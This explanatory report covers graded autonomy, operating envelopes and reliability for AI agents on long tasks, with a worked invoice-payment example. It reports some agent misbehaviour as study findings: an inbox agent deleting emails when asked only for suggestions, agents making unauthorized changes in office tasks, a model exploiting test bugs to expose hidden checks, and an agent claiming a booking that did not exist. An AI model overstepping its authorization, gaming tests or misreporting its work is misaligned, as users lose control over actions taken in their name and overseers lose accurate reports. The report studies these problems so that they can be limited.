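# Graded autonomy and scope limits for AI agents on long, consequential tasks

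## AI agents, chains of actions and operating envelopes

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) that pursues a goal by choosing and using tools over several steps. Companies and public bodies use agents to write software, answer customers, correct records and sometimes make payments. Graded autonomy means setting separate limits on what an agent may do, to which things, up to what amount, for how long and with whose approval, rather than simply switching it between "supervised" and "autonomous". It matters most on long tasks, where an agent may take hundreds of steps without anyone watching each one, and a few of those steps are hard to reverse.

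### From answers to actions

The field has no agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead lists common features, which are some independent planning, deciding and acting, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has set. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, is stricter. It requires an agent to work in a loop, in which it plans, acts with the available tools, observes the result and repeats. A chatbot that drafts a reply to a supplier stops when the text is finished, whereas an agent built on the same model can first look up the order, find that the quantities differ from the invoice, and fetch the delivery note.

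Each action of this kind, such as reading a file, sending an email or making a payment, is a tool call. The model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and the details (payee, amount, date), and a surrounding program, the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. Some writers reserve "scaffold" for the parts that add memory or particular tools, but Anthropic's testing guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "scaffold" and "harness" as synonyms. Since every request passes through the harness, engineers can also use it to refuse a request or hold it for a person to review.

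A run is one execution of a task from first step to last, and its trajectory is the sequence of steps. Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent can report that the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. A reader can check a chatbot's work by checking its text, because the text is all it produces, but checking the booking agent's work requires looking in the database.

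When an agent acts on its own, people also lose the chance to catch its mistakes before they take effect. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) describe the step from advising to acting as the point where "failures become actions rather than advice". A clerk may notice a duplicate invoice when a model recommends paying it, but if an agent pays it, the clerk can only notice after the money has moved. Human review is imperfect, since bad advice also leads people to bad decisions, but it can stop some mistakes. Within a run, the results of one step feed the next, so an early mistake can compound. IMDA gives the example of a made-up inventory figure that leads later steps to order far too much stock, or too little.

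### Capability, permission and autonomy

People use the word "autonomous" for several different properties of an agent, and an organisation that confuses them will set the wrong limits.

Capability is what the model and harness together can do competently. The action space is everything the agent is technically able to do with its tools and permissions. The two can vary independently. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a method for deciding whether and how to deploy an agent, points out that the same language model can be used in a read-only assistant or in an agent with authority to change operational records. A mediocre model with a payment tool can make payments that a brilliant model without one cannot. "Computer use" agents have the widest action spaces because their main tool is an ordinary screen and browser, which lets them do whatever a person at that machine could do.

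The authorization scope is what the person or organisation has permitted the agent to do, which may be much less than its action space allows. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a woman who asks her agent to go through her work inbox and suggest messages to archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. She checks and finds that the deleted emails were only promotions. Deleting them was within the agent's action space but outside its authorization scope, because she had asked only for suggestions. This is overreach, an action outside the authorization scope that involves no attacker and is usually meant to help with the task. Zhang and colleagues hold that overreach is a breach whether or not it causes harm, since the user has lost some control over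 what happens in her name and may have to answer for it at work.

Part of the problem is that agents receive much of their authority in ordinary language, which leaves room for interpretation, whereas conventional software fixes permissions in advance by role. Engineers can reduce this problem with least privilege, the security rule that a program gets only the permissions its present task needs, but they can seldom eliminate it. For example, an agent that clears out spam needs a delete tool, which can also delete contracts.

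Autonomy is how far an agent decides and acts without a person, and it varies independently of the action space. IMDA illustrates this with two versions of a software engineering agent. One can search and read any file on its own initiative but cannot write to any, so it has a lot of autonomy in a small action space. The other can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step or by following a fixed procedure, so it has little autonomy in a large action space. IMDA counts freedom to choose the steps as part of autonomy, whereas Reid and colleagues look mainly at how often the agent pauses for a person. An autonomy level is an agent's place on a stated scale of autonomy, and several rival scales exist.

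Employers already make these distinctions for people: a member of staff may be able to do a job alone and still need a signature first. Zheng and colleagues describe two deployed systems that the company treats the same way. One can find gaps in drilling data, diagnose the cause and launch the repair, all from a single instruction, but it works under supervision because a badly judged repair can corrupt other data downstream. The other answers engineers' questions about oil-field equipment and only advises, because nobody can take back a wrongly sized part once it is down the well. Their account shows that a company can give an agent less autonomy than it could handle, but it includes no error or incident figures, so it doesn't establish how much harm that prevents.

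Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out a limit to the comparison with staff. Employees often hold back from things they are able and allowed to do, out of professional judgment or fear for their jobs. A company cannot assume the same restraint in software, so it has to write down for an agent some of the limits that its staff observe without being told.

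### An invented example: fifty supplier invoices

In a hypothetical example, an agent processes supplier invoices for a company. One run handles 50 invoices in about 200 tool calls. For each invoice, the agent reads the email, matches the invoice to a purchase order, writes an entry to the ledger and schedules the payment. The average payment is £2,000, so a run commits about £100,000. The agent can also change a supplier's bank details in the company's records, but it needs to do this only when the supplier has moved to a new account.

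| Tool call | Calls in a typical run | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read an email | 50 | There is nothing to undo |
| Match an invoice to an order | 50 | Yes, by matching it again, if no payment has gone out on the strength of it |
| Write to the ledger | 50 | Yes, with a correcting entry |
| Schedule a payment | 50 | Yes until a cut-off; after that, only with other people's cooperation |
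| Change a supplier's bank details | Usually none | The record, yes; payments already sent to the wrong account, perhaps not |

IMDA lists payments among irreversible actions, along with permanent deletions and outgoing messages, but some scheduled payments can be revoked. In the UK, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* generally prevent a payer from revoking an order once the payer's bank or other provider has received it. If the two have agreed a later payment date, however, the payer can revoke the order until the end of the business day before that date. A company can therefore give itself time to catch an agent's mistakes by having payments scheduled for a later date. If the agent schedules a payment on Monday for Friday, the company can revoke it until the close of business on Thursday.

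Once a supplier's bank details are changed, every payment to that supplier goes to the new account until someone restores the old details. Restoring them takes a moment but doesn't recover the money already sent, so the change is more serious than it looks. It looks like the mildest entry in the table because it alters only a few digits in one record. Reid and colleagues call this "cross-boundary irreversibility", meaning that once an action or a piece of data has crossed into another organisation, the first organisation cannot reverse it alone and has to wait on people or courts.

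Reversibility is a matter of degree. It depends on how fully someone can undo an action's effects and how much time, effort or money that takes. It differs from reach, which is how many people, records or systems, or how much money, one action can affect. For example, a scheduled payment affects one invoice, while a change to a supplier's bank details affects every later payment to that supplier.

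### Why a single switch fits badly

Any single autonomy setting is too loose for some of this agent's calls or too tight for others, because the calls in a run carry different risks. If the company sets the agent to "autonomous", it may change bank details as freely as it reads email. If the company sets it to "supervised" and requires approval for everything, a person has to review about 200 requests per run, half of them for reading and matching. At thirty seconds each, that takes an hour and forty minutes, most of it spent on steps that could do no direct damage.

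Real traffic looks similarly mixed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 998,481 tool calls that customers made through the company's public interface. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer; 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. On those figures, if a person had to approve every action, nearly all of the approvals would be for calls that someone could undo. The figures are uncertain, however, because Claude classified the calls itself, one at a time and without seeing whole runs. Nearly half of the calls also came from software engineering, where actions are comparatively easy to undo. Anthropic warns that the averages can hide riskier deployments. The invoice agent would be one of these, because a quarter of its calls schedule payments that become irrevocable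 within days.

Tool makers have begun to grade tools by what they can do. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers label each tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or reaching outside systems. The cautious default for an unlabelled tool is to assume that it can write, destroy and reach outside systems, and that it is unsafe to call twice. The labels are only hints, so a harness cannot treat them as guarantees. They are also too coarse to distinguish a £20 payment from a £200,000 payment made through the same tool.

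### The operating envelope

An operating envelope is the full set of limits within which an agent may act without asking, together with what happens at each limit. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes the idea as a region with an edge: inside it the agent acts, at the edge it must ask, and beyond it the agent must escalate or abstain. Writers divide the limits up differently, but the lists in Cuneo and colleagues and in Shajari overlap heavily, and between them they cover these dimensions:

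- Actions: which kinds of tool call the agent may make, and which it may never make.
- Objects: which accounts, records, systems and outside parties those calls may touch.
- Size: the largest sum of money or number of records that one action may affect.
- Cumulative limits: caps on the total of many actions, such as all money paid or all messages sent.
- Duration: when the permission starts and when it lapses.
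- Resources: how much computing, time and retrying the agent may spend on the task.
- Environment: the settings and conditions in which the permission holds, for instance a test system or the live one.
- Approval points: the places in a run where the agent must stop until a person or another system allows the next action.
- Delegation: whether the agent may hand any of its authority to other agents.
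- Escalation and revocation: where the agent turns when it meets a limit, and what ends its permission early.

A run stays within its envelope only if every step does, so one bad step in 200 puts the whole run outside it. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) writes this as a condition on the whole trajectory: at each step, the action must be permitted, the subject matter must lie within the agent's domain, and all standing conditions and regulatory rules must hold. Checking each step separately misses cumulative exposure unless the harness also keeps running totals. Fifty payments of £2,000 would each pass a £5,000 cap but total £100,000. Cuneo and colleagues therefore want the deployment decision to cover the sequence of actions and the aggregate exposure.

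Shajari shows mathematically why a single autonomy level cannot replace the list. The notation A ⪯ B means that envelope A is no more permissive than envelope B on any dimension, so B allows every request that A allows. This relation is only a partial order, which means that for some pairs neither A ⪯ B nor B ⪯ A is true. For example, one envelope might let the invoice agent pay up to £10,000 to any of ten known suppliers, while another lets it pay up to £500 to anybody. Neither contains the other, so it makes no sense to ask which agent is more autonomous. An autonomy level can still be a useful summary, as in Cuneo and colleagues' method, where the envelope sets the limits and each action has its own conditions. Their fictional banking assistant may read a client's account data within its scope without asking, but it needs the client's approval for every payment.

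### The chance of a failure and the size of the loss

How tight an operating envelope should be depends on how likely something is to go wrong and how much harm it would do. IMDA groups the features of a deployment by which of these they affect. More autonomy and more complex tasks make failure more likely, while access to sensitive data, permission to write as well as read, and actions that are hard to reverse increase the potential harm. Access to outside systems increases both, because it gives attackers a way in and lets damage spread to those systems.

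The expected loss from one kind of mistake is its probability multiplied by the loss it causes. Suppose the invoice agent miscodes one ledger entry in 50, and each error costs £20 of a clerk's time to fix. The expected loss is 40p per entry. Suppose it also sends one payment in 1,000 to the wrong account, and the company loses the full £2,000 each time. The expected loss is then £2 per payment, five times as much, even though the mistake is twenty times rarer. These averages are still a poor guide to the worst case. If the account number on file is wrong, the company keeps paying the wrong party until the real supplier reports the missing money.

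## How the chance of failure grows with the length of a task

The simplest model of a long run treats each step as an independent trial with the same probability of success, p. The run succeeds only if all N steps do, which has probability p^N. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 90% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake. By 69 steps, the chance is just below half. At 99.9% per step, the chance doesn't fall below half until 693 steps.

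The invoice agent makes about 200 tool calls in a run. If it gets each call right 99.9% of the time, the chance that it gets them all right is 0.999^200, or about 82%, so nearly one run in five contains a mistake. To reduce that to one run in a hundred, the agent would have to make no more than about one mistake in 20,000 calls.

How much damage a wrong decision does depends on how the steps connect. The 50 invoices are nearly separate jobs, so a mismatched order usually affects one supplier and leaves the other 49 invoices correct. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, treats such work as many short tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. In debugging, each fix can expose the next problem, and a wrong fix can waste all the work after it. The formula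 gives the chance of at least one mistake in both kinds of work, but only in work like debugging is that close to the chance of the whole task failing.

### Constant, falling and rising hazards

Real agents need not be equally reliable at every step. The hazard at a step is the chance that the run fails there, given that it has not failed so far. If h₁ is the hazard at the first step, h₂ at the second and so on, the chance of getting through N steps is:

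(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_N)

When all the hazards are equal, this reduces to p^N. A falling hazard means most of the risk comes early, for instance because the agent may misunderstand the request. A run that survives the first steps has probably got the request right. A rising hazard means later steps are riskier, perhaps because the agent has more old results to keep track of. The table compares three invented agents.

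| Agent | Hazard per step | No failure by step 20 | By step 200 | By step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1% throughout | 98% | 82% | 67% |
| Falling | 1% for 10 steps, then 0.05% | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| Rising | 0.02% for 100 steps, then 0.18% | 99.6% | 82% | 57% |

A company that tested these agents only on 200-step runs would find them equally reliable. If it doubled the length of the runs, the third agent would fail far more often than the second. The company would also want to check the second agent early in a run and the third late.

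### Time horizons

Researchers seldom know an agent's chance of failing at each step. More often, they know which tasks it finished from a set of different lengths. The standard summary of such results is the 50% time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

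METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before an agent's chance of success falls to 50%. It pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent several times on every task, fits a smooth curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

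A 27-hour horizon describes how demanding a task is for a person, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The horizon also doesn't convert into a number of tool calls. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, instead defines a task's horizon by the number of decisions or actions it needs. That measure is more relevant to the invoice agent, which makes 200 calls that would each be quick for a person.

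The horizon figures are also rough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version of the test, had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a 27-hour horizon, that would mean a range of about 12 to 62 hours.

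Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test, for example by submitting code that exposed a task's hidden checks. The time horizon METR measured depended heavily on how it detected and scored these runs.

Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of how long a task can be for models to succeed 80% of the time. For the best models of September 2026, an extrapolation on METR's scale gave 26.7 hours, while internal figures reported by OpenAI and Google imply about 12 and 9 minutes. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 26.7-hour estimate comes from a general capability index, and the companies may define tasks and success differently. But METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people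 judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

### The dispute over hazards within a task

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that METR's data fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Getting through the first hour would then not improve an agent's chances in the second. Success rates would fall exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon would be the agent's half-life. An agent with a two-hour half-life would complete half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and one in sixteen eight-hour tasks.

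Ord changed position in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which relied on a new analysis that fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. Under this distribution, the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the scale and k the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and mostly around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower hazards throughout, but k had barely changed.

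The revision matters most for tasks much longer or shorter than an agent's 50% horizon. With k at 0.6, the agent would succeed about 20% of the time on a task four times as long as that horizon, compared with 6% under a constant hazard. On a task a tenth as long as the horizon, it would succeed 84% of the time instead of 93%.

However, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that a horizon curve alone is not enough to tell whether the hazard falls during a task. Each point on the curve comes from different tasks, which differ in difficulty as well as length. If half the tasks in a test had a constant hazard of 0.1% per minute and the other half 5%, average success would be 79% on ten-minute tasks, 46% on 100-minute tasks and 41% on 200-minute tasks. The curve would drop steeply and then flatten because the agent would fail nearly all the high-hazard tasks of 100 minutes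 or more, so almost all the successes at those lengths would be on low-hazard tasks. A curve could flatten in the same way if agents became safer as they went along.

METR's results show this kind of variety. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Ord had noted in 2025 that averaging over different constant hazard rates could make the overall rate appear to fall.

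METR's fitted curve is log-logistic, so the chance of success on a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. Zhao showed that if tasks can differ in hidden difficulty, a curve with slope β is compatible with any within-task shape k of at least β. With a slope of 0.8, the hazard within each task could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2), and the curve would be identical. A Weibull fit of 0.6 therefore shows only that k is at least 0.6.

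### What repeated runs add

Running an agent more than once on the same task helps separate the two explanations. An agent that succeeds half the time would succeed on both of two runs 25% of the time if all tasks of a given length were equally hard, but 50% of the time if it always solved half the tasks and never solved the others. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, cite an example from a test of customer-service agents. GPT-4o, an older model, succeeded on 61% of single attempts, and it succeeded on all eight attempts at a task 25% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, the second figure would be about 2%, so the tasks must have differed greatly in difficulty.

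In Zhao's model, k can be estimated from how much runs agree. If the curve has a slope of 0.8, then at the task length where one run succeeds half the time, two runs would both succeed 33% of the time for a k of 0.8, 36% for a k of 1, and 43% for a k of 2. These differences are small, so estimating k takes many tasks.

Even then, researchers can read k as a hazard within a task only if they assume that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this assumption in four preregistered experiments. Each task was a chain of small sums in which each answer fed into the next, and a 24-step task was exactly the first 24 steps of a 48-step task. Each experiment used 100 new chains, with eight runs of each chain at each length.

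| Experiment | Model | Steps compared | Drop in runs with those steps all correct, when the task was twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | First 24 | 15.5 percentage points |
| Replication, two settings | Qwen3-8B | First 24 | 14.0 and 12.8 points |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | First 24 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | First 48 | 31.5 points |

In the pilot, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. On Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that models read). On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the effect. The experiments show that the assumption can fail badly, but these are small open models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size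 of the effect may not carry over to current agents at work.

Zhao also reanalyzed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that hazards fall within tasks. The estimates pointed to rising hazards for all five of the strongest models in the older of METR's two data releases, and for three out of five in the newer one. But those estimates depend on the assumption that failed in the experiments, and they would look the same if longer tasks were simply harder from the start. Neither Ord's claim that hazards fall nor the opposite claim is therefore proven, and an organisation that needs to know has to record where mistakes occur in its own runs.

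### Task length at 99% success

A company that can tolerate only one failure in a hundred needs to know an agent's 99% horizon, and the 50% horizon is of little use to it. The 99% horizon depends heavily on the shape of the curve relating success to task length. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, a constant hazard gives a success rate of 0.5^(t/27) on a task of t hours. This equals 99% when t is 27 × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or about 23 minutes. Under a log-logistic curve with slope 0.8, (t/27)^0.8 must equal 1/99, which gives about 5 minutes. A Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives less than a minute and a half.

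All three are illustrations, since they assume a curve's shape and extend it to tasks far shorter than those the agent fails half the time. Ord found an even wider gap between fitted curves, with the Weibull 99% horizon one-twentieth of the log-logistic one, and the data could not show which was right. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the estimate.

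Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, across 228 tasks and 26 AI models, the difficulty of a task for AI hardly changed as the time a human needs for it rose from 2 to 30 minutes. This is another reason for caution, because the 5-minute and 23-minute figures both fall in this range, where task length is a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed.

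The gap could have serious consequences in high-stakes work. Suppose a company accepts a 1% failure rate and, assuming a constant hazard, lets its agent take on tasks of up to 23 minutes. It expects about 10 failures in 1,000 tasks of that length, but it would get about 33 if the log-logistic curve is right and about 53 if the Weibull curve is. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks. The company would therefore do better to measure failures on its own work than to extrapolate from a published horizon.

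### Errors that persist

Although we have assumed so far that a mistake ends the run, agents often continue after one, and the mistake affects what they do next. Sinha and colleagues scored language models step by step and found that a model was more likely to make a mistake when its earlier mistakes were still in its context.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this in realistic work. It covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, including runs by frontier Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini models. In the software and computer-use runs, which had labels for every step, an agent was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to get a step wrong if the previous one was wrong. This may be partly because hard tasks produce many mistakes even when one doesn't cause the next. But when Rahman and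 colleagues used a model to trace the causes, they found that earlier mistakes had led to many of the later ones. Faulty actions were the most common mistakes, though the mistakes that started a failure were more often errors of reasoning or planning.

Because mistakes cluster, a company cannot use the average error rate per step alone to work out how many runs will fail. Suppose the invoice agent still gets one call in 1,000 wrong, but the wrong calls come in groups of ten. Only about 2% of runs would then contain mistakes, instead of 18%, but each of those runs would contain ten.

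Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine models on artificial tasks of up to 32 steps. Success fitted the p^N pattern better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal takes this fall as a sign of a rising hazard, but it could also occur if the chance of a first mistake stayed constant. The agents rarely recovered from a mistake, so the share of runs that already contained one would grow and lower the average accuracy of later steps.

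The models in that study were weak by current standards. They included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and open models with as few as 1.2 billion parameters. In the one task where the agent had to choose its own tool calls, GPT-4o-mini succeeded every time at four steps and only 7% of the time at sixteen. Current agents routinely work for more than sixteen steps, so the study is weak evidence about their failure rates. Mittal also found that success fell faster with length when the models could see less of their history, which developers often shorten to save money. That finding may apply better to current agents.

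Length also matters more in some kinds of work than others. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models through 23,392 attempts at tasks that take people anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours. The average score, which included partial credit for finished parts, fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. Open models trail the best closed ones, so the scores are probably out of date. The contrast still suggests that the invoice agent, whose work is closer to document processing, may be less affected by length than a coding agent would be. None of the ten models did better on long tasks when the harness gave them an extra memory of earlier steps, and some did worse.

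*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines where persistent errors begin. In one example, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then waited 81 turns for a reply that never came. The log showed what had gone wrong, but the agent never acted on it.

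In their main study, Wang and colleagues analyzed 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The original error came a median of 18% of the way through the run, which would be around call 36 in a 200-call run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure. No agent acted on it in 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all the failures.

These figures are limited because Claude did the annotation and the runs came from older systems. The sample also contained no successful runs, so it cannot show how often agents notice such evidence and save the task. The early median does not show that hazards fall, because a constant hazard would produce much the same median if it were high enough to make about 97% of runs fail.

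### Detection and recovery

A mistake that something catches and repairs need not ruin the run. A simple model includes this by giving each step three probabilities: e, the chance of a mistake; d, the chance that the agent, a person or a check notices it in time; and r, the chance that whoever notices it repairs it fully. The chance of an unrepaired mistake at a step is then e × (1 − d × r), and the chance of a run without one is:

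(1 − e × (1 − d × r))^N

The table applies the formula to the invoice agent's 200 calls, with invented values.

| Case | Mistakes per call (e) | Noticed (d) | Repaired if noticed (r) | Runs with no unrepaired mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.1% | 0% | – | 82% |
| Some checks | 0.1% | 50% | 60% | 87% |
| Some checks, half the mistakes | 0.05% | 50% | 60% | 93% |
| Good detection and repair | 0.1% | 95% | 95% | 98% |
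| Good detection, no repair | 0.1% | 95% | 0% | 82% |
| No checks, a fifth of the mistakes | 0.02% | 0% | – | 96% |

An agent that has good checks and repairs the mistakes they catch can therefore be more reliable than one that makes a fifth as many mistakes but has no checks. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that checks raise no false alarms, so it probably overstates how reliable real systems are.

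In these two studies, agents recovered from mistakes much less often than in the fourth row. Rahman and colleagues found that agents solved the task after their first mistake in 30.5% of runs and never detected the mistake in 38.5%. In Wang and colleagues' sample of failures, an agent or a check flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

An agent that notices more of its mistakes does not always recover from more of them. In Rahman and colleagues' study, software agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered with the help of failing tests and error messages. Computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but got less help from their environment and stayed stuck. An organisation may therefore gain more from a dependable outside check, such as comparing each payment with its purchase order, than from telling the agent to be careful.

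Another language model cannot yet dependably find an agent's mistakes. Rahman and colleagues asked six strong models to find the first mistake in a run. The highest accuracy was 26.8% on software runs and 32.3% on computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as runs grew longer. A small model they trained for the task did better. When they used it to pick the best of several attempts, success on a set of computer-use tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. That method suits unreleased code but not payments, because each attempt could move real money.

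Returning an agent to an earlier point works only if that point was sound. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failures. In another 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or rule again. Zhao had better results with a fresh start from a checked value. When the model received the correct answer to step 24 and did steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short task. For the invoice agent, this would mean starting each batch from ledger balances that were reconciled while the company could still revoke the payments.

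## How stakes and reversibility set the size of the damage

A mistake that nobody repairs can cost anything from a minute of a clerk's time to a year's profit. For one kind of action in a run, the expected loss is:

number of actions × chance that each is wrong × severity × reach × share that nobody can recover

Severity is the harm to each thing within the action's reach. Suppose each of the invoice agent's 50 payments again has a 0.001 chance of going to the wrong account, but the company now recovers half of the misdirected money. If each payment covers one £2,000 invoice, the expected loss is 50 × 0.001 × £2,000 × 1 × 0.5, or £50 per run.

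A mistake can do more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. Its reach can grow because it keeps affecting new things, and the share of the damage that nobody can recover can grow because a deadline for undoing it passes. A wrong change to a supplier's bank details has both effects. Suppose the supplier sends ten invoices a week for £2,000 each and complains after four weeks that no money has arrived. By then 40 payments have gone to a stranger's account, and if the stranger has emptied it, the company has lost £80,000. If a clerk had noticed on the first day, after two payments, the company would have lost at most £4,000.

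This kind of loss is hard to see in an average. If the agent makes such a change once in 10,000 runs, it adds only £8 to the expected loss per run, which looks trivial beside the £50 from misdirected payments. But a company that does 250 runs a year would see about a dozen misdirected payments, costing roughly £12,500 in total, and could budget for them. It would have a 97.5% chance of losing nothing to bank-detail changes that year and a 2.5% chance of losing £80,000. The company also couldn't conclude much from a first year without a wrong change. After 250 such runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% per run at 95% confidence, for an expected loss of about £950 per run.

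Risk scores can hide a tail in the same way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility and "blast radius", its term for reach. An agent that scores 3 for reversibility and 1 for everything else averages 1.17, and on the average alone, anything below 1.5 is low-risk. ARC still rates the agent high-risk, because a single 3 is enough for that rating. As a result, the top tier holds very different agents. One that can send a single irrevocable £20 payment may get the same rating as one that can empty the company's account.

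### Irreversible calls in long runs

In Anthropic's usage data, 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. If such calls occurred independently at that rate, the chance of at least one would be 33% in a 50-call run, 80% in a 200-call run (1 − 0.992^200), and 98% in a 500-call run.

An irreversible call is not necessarily wrong. If one in 1,000 calls of every kind is wrong, a 200-call run with the average share of irreversible calls has a 0.16% chance of including a wrong irreversible call. The invoice agent, which makes 50 payments in its 200 calls, has a 4.9% chance of sending at least one wrong payment. Another 50 payments would double its expected loss of £50, while another 200 calls to read emails would add almost nothing to it directly.

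Irreversible calls are not spread randomly across runs. An agent that answers customers may send dozens of emails in a run, while one that reviews code may never send any. If all the irreversible calls came from one run in ten, those runs would contain 16 each on average and the rest would contain none. The 80% figure is therefore an illustration, and a company needs to count the calls in its own runs. A run can also contain very few actions that matter. Wang and colleagues counted 98 actions in the run of the agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner", and only two of them changed anything outside the agent.

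Mistakes are also more common when records are linked. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agents made changes that the user had not authorized in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The overall rate was 9.4% when the item to be changed stood alone, 22.1% when it belonged to something larger, such as a series of meetings, and 21.0% when related records were in several tools. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the links may not be the cause.

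Links between records also let a mistake spread further, so the tasks where mistakes are more likely can also be the ones where they do more damage. When that happens, multiplying the average chance of a mistake by its average size understates the expected loss. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 10% chance of a £100 mistake and the other half have a 20% chance of a £1,000 mistake. The expected loss is £105 per task, but multiplying the averages gives only £82.50.

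### What makes an action reversible

Approval does not make an action easier to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, which depends on how the tool works and how hard a rollback is in practice. A caseworker can easily amend a pending note, but reversing a submitted filing takes a formal cancellation or an appeal, whether an official or an agent decided to submit it. In the formula, a manager who checks a payment reduces the chance that it is wrong, but not the amount the company loses if it is.

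*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. The person or agent responsible must already have the authority to restore it without anyone else's help. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed version. A log of old bank details meets only the first condition. The paper sorts actions into five classes, shown here with invented examples for the invoice agent.

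| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading an email |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved state that no outsider has seen | Editing a private draft of the payment list |
| Compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, that reaches an acceptable result | Buying a supplier report that is refundable for a fixed fee |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Sending a payment that only the recipient's bank can retrieve |
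| Irreversible | Nothing can recall it or make up for it | Emailing confidential prices to a competitor |

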